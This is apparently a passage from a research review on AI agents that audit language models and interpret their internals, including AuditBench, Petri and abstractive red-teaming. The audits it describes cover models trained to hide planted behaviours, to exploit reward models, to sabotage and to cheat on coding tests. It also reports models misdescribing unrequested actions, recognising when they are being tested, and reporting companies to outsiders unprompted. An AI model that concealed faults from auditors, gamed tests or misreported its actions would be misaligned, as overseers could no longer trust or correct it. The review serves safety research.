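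In the April study, Wen and colleagues described one of the agents' successful methods as "alien". The method keeps the training examples whose labels best match how the strong model already groups similar examples internally, and it reached a PGR of 0.75. It could lead to an alignment discovery if somebody explained why it works and used the explanation to predict something new, which Wen and colleagues don't do.

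These studies mainly demonstrate one of the three things that automated research might produce, which is higher scores on known problems. A3 also finds new instances of known faults. None of the studies reports a phenomenon that nobody was looking for, but they weren't set up to find one. The August agents trained many hundreds of models on narrow sets of data, the kind of training through which researchers had come across emergent misalignment. But in the ten main searches, the benchmarks and audits tested only for the failure that the agents were trying to fix, and the other checks covered general knowledge, arithmetic and following instructions. If one of those models had developed strange opinions on an unrelated subject, its scores would probably not have shown it. Anthropic has released the code for these searches, so other researchers could repeat them and ask each trained model the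 kind of unrelated question that Betley asked.

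## Experiments in which agents look for hidden behaviour

An agent could put unrelated questions to every model that a training search produces. If the agent reported nothing strange, researchers would want to know how often it misses things. They can test this by training an oddity into a model on purpose, without telling the agent, and seeing whether the agent finds it. Ordinary models don't work for this test because nobody has a complete list of their oddities.

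### Planting a behaviour

Anthropic first ran such a test, which it calls an auditing game, with human investigators. One team secretly trained a model to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. The model learned 52 odd behaviours that all served this goal. Anthropic asked four other teams to investigate. After letting them explore freely, it told them about one of the 52 behaviours and asked for the underlying cause. The three teams with access to the model and its training data all found the hidden goal, but the fourth, which could only talk to the model, did not.

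When researchers plant a behaviour in a model, they know what an auditor should find, so they can count misses as well as finds. A person can take each test only once, because afterwards they know the answer, whereas researchers can restart an agent from the same point as often as they like. Expert human auditors are also scarce. In July 2025, Anthropic tested three auditing agents on models with planted behaviours.

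| Agent | What it started with | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Investigator | The model from the auditing game, with tools for chatting, searching training data and looking at the model's internals | Found the hidden goal in 13% of single investigations and 42% of pooled ones |
| Evaluation agent | A written description of a behaviour, for which it had to build a test | In 88% of runs, the test told models with the behaviour from models without it |
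| Red-teaming agent | No description of the behaviour | Surfaced 7 of 10 planted behaviours |

The evaluation agent can measure a behaviour that somebody has already described, so it is useful after a discovery but can't make one. The red-teaming agent comes closest to an open search. It holds hundreds of probing conversations in parallel and picks out those that look concerning. A person then has to review the many conversations it picks out, so the seven successes depended on a human reader as well as on the agent. According to the technology news site VentureBeat, both agents had trouble with subtle behaviours, such as a slight bias towards self-promotion, and with behaviours that are hard to provoke.

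### Pooling many investigations

The investigator's main weakness was that it fixated on its early hypotheses. Anthropic's remedy was to run many investigators in parallel and pass their findings to another agent, which tried to work out the answer from them. This raised the success rate from 13% to 42%. (VentureBeat gives the single-run rate as 10–13%.)

This is direct evidence that running more investigators can make up for weak judgment. The individual investigators were no better than before and had the same tools, but there were more of them. If each one fixates on a different idea, a few will fixate on the right one.

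The same figures suggest how much a laboratory loses by failing to recognise a right answer it already has. The pooling agent began with ten reports picked at random. If each had an independent 13% chance of being correct, at least one would be correct about 75% of the time, yet the pooling agent succeeded only 42% of the time. So in at least a third of its attempts, it probably had a correct report among the ten and still gave the wrong answer. Someone who could always recognise a correct report would have reached 42% with four investigations, or with six if single investigations really succeed only 10% of the time.

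All these figures come from one game with one model. Anthropic also used the game to develop the investigator and warns that the results may therefore be unrepresentative, despite its precautions against overfitting.

### Fifty-six models with something to hide

Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a larger test, *AuditBench*, planting 14 behaviours in versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model. One version always flatters the user. Another subtly favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and a third gives Anthropic researchers nothing but praise while treating everyone else normally.

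Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in four ways, producing 56 models. Half the models learned from sample conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and the other half from 40,000 invented documents that described it. The models often confessed when asked, so the team also trained them not to, using a milder method for half the models and a stricter one, which penalised confessions directly, for the rest. In an earlier version of the results, they reported that the stricter method reduced the share of test prompts on which the document-trained models confessed from about 51% to about 2%.

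An investigator agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, then questioned each model and submitted up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. The agent succeeded if another model judged any of the guesses correct. The researchers compared 13 sets of tools and ran the agent 16 times on each model with each set, for a total of 11,648 investigations. The agent could always chat with the model, and most of the tools supplemented the chat.

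| What the agent could use | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Chat only | 35.5% |
| Chat, plus one of three unusual ways of prompting the model | 34.5–35.0% |
| The same, with forced openings tried in batches | 51.6% |
| The same, with simulated user messages tried in batches | 53.2% |
| The same, with raw text completion tried in batches | 58.0% |
| Chat, plus results from the auditing tool Petri | 30.9% |
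| Chat, plus "honesty steering" of the model's internal activity | 22.3% |

The three unusual ways of prompting were writing the first words of the model's reply, having the model write the user's next message, and having it continue text with no chat format. None made a difference when the agent had to use it one prompt at a time. When a helper model wrote 20 or 100 varied prompts at once and returned all the answers, success rose by 16 to 23 points. This is another case in which volume clearly helped, and here too the attempts were varied.

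Most of the gain came from the models trained on documents. Batches of text completions exposed the hidden behaviour in more than 80% of investigations of these models, probably because a model trained on thousands of documents about its quirk will reproduce parts of them when it continues a text. A quirk that arises by accident does not come from training on such documents. On models trained on conversations and given the stricter training against confession, no tool beat plain chat by more than 2.1 points, and nine of the twelve tools did worse than plain chat.

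Allowing the agent ten guesses also makes it look more useful than it would be for screening models. If exactly one guess is right in each successful investigation, a laboratory would have to check about 17 guesses for each planted behaviour it found, even with the best tool. However, some of the guesses counted as wrong may describe real quirks that Llama already had, which Sheshadri and colleagues did not remove.

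### Having the evidence without finding the answer

The researchers also tested the tools without the agent, by checking whether their output contained good evidence of the hidden behaviour. It often did, but the agent still failed. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap" and give three reasons for it, which correspond to different steps in making a discovery.

Agents often failed to run useful experiments. In two thirds of the investigations where text completion was available one prompt at a time, they never tried it. When they could write the first words of the model's reply, they often chose words it would probably have used anyway, which reveals nothing. The batch tools largely avoided this problem by choosing experiments for the agent.

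Agents also had trouble telling real signs of hidden behaviour from false ones. Honesty steering adjusts a model's internal activity to make it more candid, but steered models often admitted to faults they didn't have, and the agents investigated these. Petri's results had a similar effect. Agents that read them questioned the model about a third as often as agents with chat alone, and half of them used their questions to pursue ideas taken from Petri, such as a desire for self-preservation. They found excessive deference to users far more often than agents with chat alone (in 41 of 64 investigations instead of 17), but found concern for animal welfare less often (in 37 instead of 60).

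In the simple screening model, a false alarm wastes only the time needed to dismiss it. In these experiments, false alarms did more harm because they drew the agent away from questions that would have revealed the hidden behaviour. A laboratory may therefore find more by giving its agents a few good signals than by giving them every available one.

Finally, agents saw good evidence and drew the wrong conclusion. One model had learned to cheat on impossible programming problems by writing code that passes only the given tests. An interpretability tool showed unusual activity related to the format of competitive programming problems, but agents asked general questions about puzzles and code and never checked for cheating. Another model became peppier as a conversation went on. The summaries described this behaviour, but agents reported it as sycophancy. They had noticed the anomaly but classified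 it as a familiar fault, and a person might overlook something new in the same way.

Sheshadri and colleagues note that it is easy to check evidence against a hypothesis but hard to come up with the right one among many possibilities. The tools helped most when they narrowed the possibilities. When asked to write user messages, the model that flatters Anthropic researchers kept inventing users who worked at Anthropic. This gave the agent a hypothesis to test, and it found the behaviour in 14 or 15 of 16 investigations of the models with the milder training against confession. Agents that could only chat with the model rarely found it.

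More capable agents may make fewer of these mistakes, as the researchers suggest, and Haiku 4.5 was a small model even in 2025. The benchmark is therefore a better guide to the kinds of mistakes agents make than to how often the best current agents make them.

### Petri, and the people who write its seeds

Petri, the source of those distracting summaries, is a tool for auditing ordinary models, with no planted behaviour. Anthropic's *Petri* (2025) describes how an audit works:

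1. A person writes a seed instruction, which is a short description of a situation to put the model in. One seed asks for a hospital where an AI system learns that administrators will shut it down if it recommends expensive treatments.
2. An auditor model acts out the situation. It plays the user, invents files and the results of any tools, and can rewind the conversation to try a different approach.
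3. The target, which is the model under test, responds as it would to a real user.
4. A judge model scores the transcript on a list of dimensions. The default list has 36, including deceiving the user, self-preservation and a catch-all for misaligned behaviour.
5. People sort the transcripts by score and read the most interesting ones.

For Petri's first release, Anthropic ran 111 seeds on 14 models. Five models took turns as auditor and as judge, which produced 7,770 transcripts and almost 39,000 sets of scores. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 scored as roughly the safest, while Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 deceived users at rates Anthropic considered concerning. These results compare models on known faults, which is Petri's main purpose.

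Some models, acting as autonomous agents inside a fictional company, tried to report wrongdoing to outsiders without being asked. Anthropic's researchers read transcripts from Claude Sonnet 3.7, proposed four factors that might explain when this happened, and used Petri to vary each one separately. To test whether the models were acting out a story in which a secret has to be exposed, the researchers wrote scenarios in which the company did nothing wrong. In one, it released clean water into the ocean while internal messages urged everyone to keep it quiet. Models still sometimes tried to report the company, though less often.

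Petri ran and scored the experiments behind this finding, but people noticed the pattern, thought of the explanation and devised the test that supported it. Anthropic had once spent more than an afternoon building an experiment on how far models depend on their written reasoning, and rebuilding it with Petri took about 15 minutes. At that speed a researcher can follow up far more hunches, which could raise the rate of discovery even if people still come up with every hunch.

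The published findings all rest on seeds that people wrote or chose. Anthropic lists this reliance on people among Petri's limitations, writing that models at the time were poor at inventing realistic scenarios or research directions from scratch, though good at producing variations on a seed. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70 seeds, bringing the total to 181, and explains that most of the work of writing them goes into brainstorming possible behaviours and situations. It advises researchers to draw on real incidents, other safety research and conversations with colleagues. Models have improved since these assessments, so the advice may already be too cautious.

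Humans also supplied the judge's list of dimensions, which limits what the scores can show. However, Anthropic observed that judge models sometimes broke the scoring rules by marking a transcript as misaligned, apparently because something else in it stood out. Anthropic gave them extra categories, such as "warrants attention", for these cases. The observation is anecdotal, but it suggests that a judge can react to something outside its instructions. A screen for unforeseen phenomena would have to do this reliably, but Anthropic warns that judges can miss subtle misalignment and flag harmless behaviour.

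Version 2.0 provides an example of how reading transcripts can add to scores. Grok 4 scored high for deceiving users. When researchers read the transcripts behind the score, they found a more specific pattern, in which the model did things nobody had asked for and then misdescribed them when questioned. The list of dimensions included deception and acting without instructions but not the combination, which researchers found by reading the transcripts.

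Much of the work on the new version went into making the tests more realistic, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and may behave better as a result. Anthropic rewrote its seeds and added a filter that makes the auditor redo any implausible message. On Claude models, the two changes together reduced the rate at which models showed awareness of being tested by a median of 47%. They also made some models take less unprompted action. Researchers investigated and found that the likely reason was that opportunities for misbehaviour had become less obvious and some models had missed them. More realistic tests can therefore reveal less, and a laboratory would need to run more of them to learn the same amount.

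### Searching over kinds of question

Petri explores situations that somebody has described. Rahn, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Abstractive Red-Teaming of Language Model Character*, instead use a search to choose what to ask about. They look for categories of user question that lead a model to break a rule. A category is a short description, such as "The query is in Chinese. The query asks about family roles." Categories are more useful than single prompts because a carefully tuned prompt may never occur again, whereas real users will keep asking questions of the same kind.

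The method needs three models. One writes categories and another writes realistic questions that fit them, both trained on data from 1.4 million real user queries. The third, a reward model, scores how badly an answer breaks a given rule. To score a category c, the system puts 16 of its questions to the target model and takes the average:

R(c) = (1/16) Σ r(x_i, y_i)

where x_i is a question, y_i is the target's answer and r is the reward model's score. A high score means that questions of this kind regularly lead to bad answers.

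Rahn and colleagues compared two ways of searching for high-scoring categories. The first trains the category writer with reinforcement learning. The reward is the highest single score among a category's answers, because this produced categories with a higher R(c) than rewarding R(c) directly. The second keeps a pool of the five questions that have drawn the worst answers so far and uses a strong model to identify what they have in common. This common feature becomes a new category. The method then tries questions from that category, from parts of it and from random categories, and updates the pool.

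They also tried random sampling, which tests many categories without directing the search. Each method could ask the target 102,400 questions, enough for random sampling to test 6,400 categories. Both directed searches did much better in every setting. For example, on the rule against advocating AI supremacy, the best category that random sampling found for Llama 3.1 8B scored 2.9 on average, compared with 11.7 for reinforcement learning and 10.9 for the pool method. The scores are meaningful only for that rule, but the gap is large compared with the variation between runs.

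This comparison included questions that openly invited bad behaviour. For the results that interested them most, the researchers added a filter that gave the lowest possible score to any question that asked for a violation too directly. The search then had to find innocent questions with bad answers, and it found a good many:

- Asked in Chinese for a timeline of future technology, Llama 3.1 8B often predicted that AI would rule over or wipe out humanity.
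- Asked in Russian for the drawbacks of Paris, Claude 3.5 Haiku often complained of "aggressive migrants".
- Asked for business ideas in the grey market for cars, which is unofficial but legal, Claude Opus 4.1 often suggested serious crimes such as staging accidents for insurance money.
- Asked for an essay about the Spring Festival, Claude Sonnet 4 reminisced about its childhood in China.

In their March 2026 summary, Rahn and colleagues write that many of these violations were ones they "didn't anticipate". They had not anticipated the triggers, but the kinds of fault were already known, because the reward model could recognise only breaches of 12 principles that people had taken from a document Anthropic uses to describe how Claude should behave. The violations may still be informative, because they show that language, format and topic can combine to produce behaviour that none of them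 would produce alone. The researchers suspect that models pick up accidental associations when developers train them on separate batches of unrelated data, but they don't test this explanation, so the discovery is incomplete.

The method shows how to search a very large space without a person choosing each question. Researchers could use it to look for other things by replacing the reward model with one that scores how far an answer departs from the tested model's usual behaviour. It is unknown whether such a score would pick out important oddities or many trivial ones.

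### Searching when nothing has been planted

Results from experiments with planted behaviours may not carry over to the discovery of unforeseen phenomena. When a behaviour is planted, the agent knows that there is something to find and the researchers can check its report against a known answer, neither of which is true of an unforeseen phenomenon.

These tests therefore provide little evidence about false alarms. Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and an agent that makes nine wrong guesses and one right one gets full marks. In a real search, most models and experiments would contain nothing new, so a laboratory would need to know how often the agent reports a finding when there is none.

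*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) reports a blind test that did include benign models. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three models that the researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, and flagged neither of the two benign ones. This is encouraging, but two benign models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate, since an auditor who wrongly flagged three quarters of benign models would still have about a 6% chance of clearing both. The saboteurs also had not been trained to conceal what they were doing.

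Another problem is that people can plant only behaviours they can imagine. Each of the 14 behaviours in AuditBench can be described in a sentence, and most belong to familiar types such as flattery, bias and cheating. An agent trained on text about these faults can guess them from slight evidence. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to detect inside a model, because training on narrow data changes a small, recognisable part of its internal activity. Anthropic acknowledges that artificial behaviours may not represent those of real models.

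An agent that does badly on AuditBench might still do well at noticing behaviours that models weren't trained to hide. Researchers trained the AuditBench models to conceal their planted behaviours, which in this respect makes those behaviours harder to find than natural ones. Most of the field's past surprises were in plain view once somebody asked. Betley's insecure-code model, for example, gave its disturbing answers openly. Planted behaviours are still the most direct way to measure what an agent misses, because a search of ordinary models doesn't show how many behaviours there were to find.

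Agents have also found things in models where nobody planted anything. Besides the results from Petri and from searching over categories, *Stress-testing model specs reveals character differences among language models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) reports a sweep of over 300,000 generated questions that set a model's principles against each other. The researchers put these questions to models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI. The answers revealed thousands of contradictions and ambiguities in the specifications, the documents that set out how models should behave. No team could have written that many questions by hand. But the researchers had already decided to look for conflicts between principles, and the sweep found many more examples of that known kind of problem.

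The best single case for automated discovery is the "spiritual bliss" pattern in Claude Opus 4, which nobody had planted or put on a list of faults. Anthropic credits its red-teaming agent with surfacing the pattern. The agent had a broad instruction to look for concerning behaviour, and it held enough varied conversations for the pattern to appear. A person then had to review the transcripts, and the pattern also turned up in conversations between two copies of the model, so the discovery may not be due to the agent alone. The case shows that an agent can bring an unforeseen behaviour to people's attention, but not how many others the agent missed.

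Agents that look for concerning behaviour might also miss behaviour that is harmless but important. For example, a judge that scores deception and power seeking would be unlikely to flag the love of owls in the subliminal learning experiments. Petri also scores bizarre behaviour that nothing in the conversation prompted, but its judge may not rate a love of owls as bizarre without information about how the model was trained. Anthropic describes evaluations like Petri as "only proxies for real-world misalignment".

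A fairer test would use a behaviour that surprised researchers when they discovered it, rather than one invented for the test. Researchers could train a model on insecure code, place it among ordinary models, and ask an agent to report anything odd about any of them, with a penalty for false alarms. The agent's training data would have to end before the discovery that such training can cause emergent misalignment, or the test would have to use a newer, unpublished finding. Otherwise the agent would only be recognising something it had read about.

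## Agents that interpret the internals of models

Most auditing agents question a model and read its answers. An interpretability agent forms and tests explanations of what happens inside the model, so it might find something unexpected that no question would reveal. A model also has a fixed number of internal parts, so a laboratory can assign agents to study all of them.

Those parts are mainly neurons, features and circuits. A neuron is a single unit of a network, which produces a number (its activation) for each piece of text or image the network processes. A feature is a pattern of activity, usually spread over many neurons, that corresponds to one concept. A circuit is a set of components that together carry out a task, such as adding three numbers.

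### The basic procedure

Interpretability agents differ in their tools, but most go through the same steps:

1. Choose a neuron, a feature or one component of a circuit.
2. Gather inputs that activate it strongly, and some that don't.
3. Propose an explanation of what it responds to or does.
4. Test the explanation. The agent can predict which new inputs will activate the component, or intervene by changing the component's activity and checking whether the model's output changes as expected.
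5. Revise the explanation if the test fails, and try again.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a tiny model that reads a row of letters and reports what fraction so far were "x". An agent saw that the size of one component's output differed between "x" and other letters, and proposed that the component detects "x". To test this, it planned to copy the component's activity from an "x" to another letter, and vice versa. If the explanation was right, the model's answer would change as if the letters themselves had changed. This test matters because a component could be active at every "x" without the model using it to count.

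### An explanation for every neuron in GPT-2

An early large project used a fixed procedure instead of an agent. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 write a short explanation for each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2, an older OpenAI model. GPT-4 then used the explanation to simulate how the neuron would respond to a text. Each explanation's score measured how well the simulated activations matched the real ones (The Decoder, *OpenAI tests whether GPT-4 can explain the workings of AI*).

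OpenAI's summary, published under the same title, reports that just over 1,000 neurons, or about one in 300, had explanations scoring at least 0.8. The procedure produced a huge catalogue of explanations, but the vast majority scored poorly. Most of the well-explained neurons were "not very interesting", and there were many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand.

People found many of the interesting neurons themselves. The paper's contributions statement credits Steven Bills with finding a "pattern break" neuron and Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron. Gao was also the first to notice that GPT-4's explanations were too broad.

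An explanation with a high score can still be wrong. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) tested whether each neuron was active on all and only the texts that its GPT-4 explanation covered, and whether the neuron played a causal role in the model's use of the concept. The most confident explanations had high error rates, and the neurons they described had little to no causal effect. OpenAI had warned that its explanations described only a correlation between text and activity.

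### Agents that design their own experiments

In *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent*, Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues at MIT (2024) also let a model choose the experiments. They built MAIA, which uses GPT-4V to study models that process images. MAIA writes short programs that call tools. One tool finds the 15 images in a standard collection that activate a neuron most strongly. Others generate or edit images, so MAIA can check, for example, whether a neuron responds to a bow tie on a child as well as on a pet. MAIA can also show images to a separate instance of GPT-4V without giving it the earlier hypotheses, which reduces the risk of confirmation bias.

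The team tested how well MAIA's descriptions of 100 neurons from each of three models predicted the neurons' responses to new images. MAIA's descriptions did better than those of MILAN, an earlier system that labels a fixed set of images, and were often about as good as those of human experts with the same tools. The team also built 85 artificial neurons with known functions. Human judges preferred MAIA's descriptions to MILAN's in 73% of comparisons and to the experts' in 53%. However, the artificial neurons responded only to simple concepts, such as stripes or a dog with a leash.

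Rott Shaham and colleagues also used MAIA to improve a classifier that had learned to identify dog breeds partly by the background. Out of 50 informative neurons, MAIA picked 22 that seemed to respond to the breed alone. A classifier rebuilt on those 22 was right 84% of the time when the backgrounds changed, compared with 73% for the original and 78% for one that used all 50. The researchers had told MAIA what kind of fault to look for, and they report that people still had to catch its confirmation bias and the conclusions it drew from too few examples.

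Later agents have kept much of this design. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) introduces a successor that can reuse the results of earlier experiments in later ones. *AnyBottle* (2026) still uses a MAIA agent to label visual concepts, with a limit of 25 rounds of experiments. DAFI, the agent in *From Input to Output* (2026), examines both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. It also stores successful revisions as "skills" for use on later features. This could save a lot of work, but it might lead the agent to explain an unfamiliar feature in familiar terms, much as some auditing agents reported growing peppiness as sycophancy.

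*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that chooses which features to explain. The user names a topic, such as Spanish. One agent finds features that are more active on texts about the topic than on other texts, and a second agent explains them. For each explanation, the second agent writes 12 texts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't. It then scores the explanation on seven measures and revises it up to four times.

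A revised explanation beat the original for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But if one original and four revised explanations were equally good and their scores differed only by chance, a revised one would score highest 80% of the time. The advantage from chance is probably smaller than this because the revisions usually resemble each other. Even so, the win rates alone don't show how much revision helps.

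### Testing is harder than proposing

Khan and colleagues could measure accuracy more directly because they used 84 small models built from known programs. Their agent, HyVE, had to work out the role of each of 163 components and then the whole circuit's task. It could try up to three explanations per component. They ran HyVE with four language models, then used three of those to run it on a ten-component circuit that adds three numbers in Llama 3 8B.

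| Model running HyVE | Soundness of test plans (0–2) | Code that ran without error | Tasks identified in small models | Roles right in Llama circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 1.71 | 52% | 63% | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.24 | 93% | 75% | 8 of 10 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.41 | 80% | 83% | 1 of 10 |
| Qwen3 Coder 30B | 0.71 | 62% | 25% | Not tried |

Apart from Qwen, the models nearly always proposed explanations that followed from their observations, but they had more trouble testing these explanations. In a small model that detects spam keywords, for instance, an agent proposed that a component combined information from earlier words, then planned a test that did not check that part of the claim. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests, but its code failed about half the time.

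Gemini did best on the small models and worst on the Llama circuit, where it often mistook activity that only correlated with the answer for a cause of it. Ten components in one circuit are a small sample, but the reversal is a reason to be cautious about relying on results from artificial models.

The final answer also doesn't always show how an agent reached it. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of the tasks to Claude Code, a general coding agent, without HyVE's fixed procedure. Claude Code identified the task as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it ran a causal test in only 15 cases, and in four it guessed from the examples without loading the model it was supposed to study. A laboratory that collected thousands of such plausible explanations could not easily tell which ones an agent had tested.

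### Labelling a component and noticing a strange one

A large set of labels is useful to someone who knows what to look for. Once researchers knew about emergent misalignment, for example, OpenAI could search 2.1 million components for its cause. But most labels don't contradict anything researchers believe. A feature that responds to informal French is not an anomaly, because no theory of language models rules it out. To find an anomaly, an agent has to know what the current theory predicts for a component and notice when the component behaves differently.

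Current agents have instructions that make this harder. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) tell their agent to find one hypothesis that explains a component's role on most of the inputs. They also ask it to address significant exceptions, but limit its summary of findings to one to three sentences. That summary could easily omit an exception that might have led to a discovery.

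A laboratory could instead use explanation scores to flag anomalies automatically. If every explanation predicts a component's activity badly, the component may be doing something that the explainer has no concept for. OpenAI notes that a neuron might represent a concept that people have no word for.

Two features from Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's study show why such a flag is hard to interpret. One was originally explained as responding to expressions of knowledge about technology and troubleshooting. When the agent revised that explanation, it found that informal French phrasing was the main trigger. The agent never settled on one explanation for the other feature, because "coding snippets and equations" and "terms related to medical research" fitted it about equally well.

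Suppose, with invented numbers, that a laboratory tests each feature on 100 texts and scores an explanation by the correlation between the predicted and the real activity. For simple yes-or-no predictions, this is

r = (ad − bc) / √[(a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)]

where a is the number of texts on which the explanation correctly predicts activity, b the number on which it wrongly predicts activity, c the number of active texts it misses, and d the number it correctly predicts to be inactive.

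The French feature is active on ten texts, all informal French posts about technology. The original explanation predicts activity on these ten and on 30 English posts about technology, which gives a = 10, b = 30, c = 0 and d = 60, for a score of 0.41. The mixed feature is active on ten texts containing code and ten about medicine. An explanation that mentions only code gives a = 10, b = 0, c = 10 and d = 80, for a score of 0.67.

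Based on these scores, the laboratory would investigate the French feature first, although the feature is ordinary and the explainer had simply missed the French. A revised explanation could raise the French feature's score to 1, while no single-topic explanation would raise the mixed feature's score above 0.67. A score that stays low after several revisions is therefore a better flag than a low first score. Even with that flag, the laboratory would have found only a feature with more than one meaning, which interpretability researchers already know to be common.

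Low scores are also too common to be very useful alone. A laboratory that flagged every GPT-2 neuron scoring below 0.8 would have about 306,000 neurons to investigate. Many of the low scores would reflect the explainer's limits, since OpenAI found that more capable models gave better explanations and that people still did better than GPT-4. In Khan and colleagues' study, even the most accurate model misclassified 21% of components, although all the components had simple, known functions. If failures to explain raised false alarms at a similar rate, the team in the earlier screening example could not investigate them all, since it reached its limit at a rate of 5%.

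Researchers can get a more useful flag by comparing a component's behavior with a specific prediction. Bills and colleagues had a simple baseline that predicted a neuron's activity from the current token alone. Dan Mossing, a member of the team, compared neurons with baselines of this kind and found many that did something less trivial, including some that respond to similes. A program can make this comparison for every neuron in a model, but it only finds departures from one specific theory, which someone has to supply.

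### Rediscovering published circuits

Researchers often test agents on circuits that people have already explained, because nobody has a full account of how a real language model works. The best-known circuit handles sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which GPT-2 should complete with "Mary". Researchers traced this ability to a group of attention heads, the components that move information between words, and assigned each head a role. For example, "name mover" heads copy the right name to the end of the sentence.

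Haklay and colleagues gave six published circuits to an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1. For each component, the agent proposed several hypotheses, designed experiments to choose between them and repeated the process until it judged its explanation adequate. It made 6,382 tool calls, about 14 per component. GPT-5 then judged whether the agent's explanations matched the published ones.

The agent often agreed with the human experts, but no more consistently than Claude did when it explained a fixed set of results in one pass. Running more experiments brought no clear gain. Haklay and colleagues point out that the agent had tested its ideas on new kinds of sentences, but the score did not reflect this.

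A more serious problem with the comparison was that an agent can appear to rediscover a circuit when it is only remembering or guessing. When the researchers asked Claude about the Mary and John circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed the attention heads and their roles from memory. During the study it had not mentioned recognising the task, and most of its explanations did not use the published terms, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect that it already knew the circuit. On a circuit that keeps track of which object is in which box, Claude denied knowing the research but still guessed a broadly correct mechanism. Success on circuits like these would be weak evidence of how an agent would do on a circuit that nobody has explained.

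To see how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the results of its experiments. Each result became

(1 − α) × real result + α × shuffled result

so that α = 0 left the evidence intact and α = 1 replaced it with noise. Accuracy fell substantially once α rose above 0.7. If Claude had been relying on memory alone, the noise would have made no difference. At lower levels accuracy barely changed, either because memory filled the gaps or because Claude could still see the pattern through the noise.

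Khan and colleagues tried to prevent the problem by leaving the Mary and John circuit out of their benchmark. The study describing the Llama addition circuit appeared after the reported training cut-offs of the models they tested on it.

Another solution is a score that needs no published answer. Haklay and colleagues reason that if two attention heads do the same job, swapping them should hardly affect the model. They swap the parts that determine where the heads look (KQ) and, separately, the parts that determine what information the heads pass on (OV). The distance between heads h₁ and h₂ is

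dist(h₁, h₂) = ½ [√JSD_KQ(h₁, h₂) + √JSD_OV(h₁, h₂)]

where each JSD, or Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the swap changes the model's predictions of the next word. A good grouping puts heads with small distances together. On the five circuits they tested this way, the experts' groupings scored between 0.02 and 0.21 on a scale from −1 to 1, while the agent's averaged between −0.13 and 0.07. Random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18.

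With such a score, a laboratory could run an agent many times and keep the best result, even for a circuit that nobody has studied. The best of the agent's 15 groupings beat the experts' on three of the five circuits. Some of that advantage must be luck, because the agent had 15 attempts. The score also measures only whether heads belong together, not whether the agent has explained what they do.

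### What agents have found that people had missed

None of these studies documents an agent discovering a new phenomenon that the researchers working with it had overlooked. The closest case concerns an attention head in Pythia-160M, a small open model. Earlier researchers had called it a "previous-token head", one that attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues' agent did not consistently find this pattern in its experiments, so the team checked the head on 150 ordinary texts. The previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases.

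The agent made a real contribution by producing results that led people to question a published claim, but the researchers recognised that the disagreement was important and ran the test that confirmed it. The finding is also modest, because the original label described the head's role in one type of sentence, and a head could play that role there while behaving differently elsewhere.

They found a similar problem in the circuit that tracks objects in boxes. The original study had described a large group of heads as fetching the name of the right object. The agent's explanations of several of these heads did not fit that description, and in tests on 500 examples some heads behaved differently from the rest. However, Claude had raised the same doubts when it explained the fixed set of results in one pass, so the agent did not need to design its own experiments to find the problem.

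In both cases, there was a published label that the agent's explanation could contradict. Khan and colleagues suggest making such comparisons by running agents on circuits that researchers have already studied, to see whether the agents reproduce the known findings or find overlooked mechanisms. A program could easily list the disagreements, but researchers would then have to check each one, because current evidence suggests that the agent's explanation will often be the wrong one.

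## Tests of whether agents notice anomalies and choose experiments well

When an interpretability agent's explanation contradicted a published label, a person decided the contradiction was worth checking. Few of the experiments so far measure whether agents can make that decision themselves or pick the experiments most likely to produce unexpected results. Researchers have begun to test both abilities, mostly outside alignment, with tasks from chemistry, neuroscience and ordinary machine learning. An agent that overlooks unexpected results in these tasks will probably overlook them in alignment experiments too.

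### Results that agents gather and then ignore

*AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, 2026) reports more than 25,000 agent runs on tasks in eight scientific domains. Some tasks followed a known procedure, such as setting up a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to work out something hidden, such as which ions a solution contained. The researchers tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS, each with two scaffolds (programs that feed a model its prompts and run its tools).

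To see how the agents reasoned, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 label the records. It first gave each step a role, such as forming a hypothesis, gathering evidence, testing a prediction or updating a belief. It then linked each step to the steps it depended on. This turned every run into a diagram that they could search for good and bad patterns of reasoning.

| Pattern | Share of runs |
|---|---|
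| The agent gathered a result and went on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| It never updated a belief | 71% |
| It revised a belief because evidence had refuted it | 26% |
| It brought several independent tests to bear on one hypothesis | 7% |

The 68% is the share of runs in which an agent ignored evidence at least once, and the ignored evidence could be a small part of all the evidence it saw. If each run produced 20 results and an agent had a 1 in 18 chance of overlooking each one, it would overlook at least one result in 68% of runs. The rate was also highest, at 82%, on the tasks with a known procedure, where many results only confirm that a step has worked. It was 60% on the tasks that required agents to test hypotheses.

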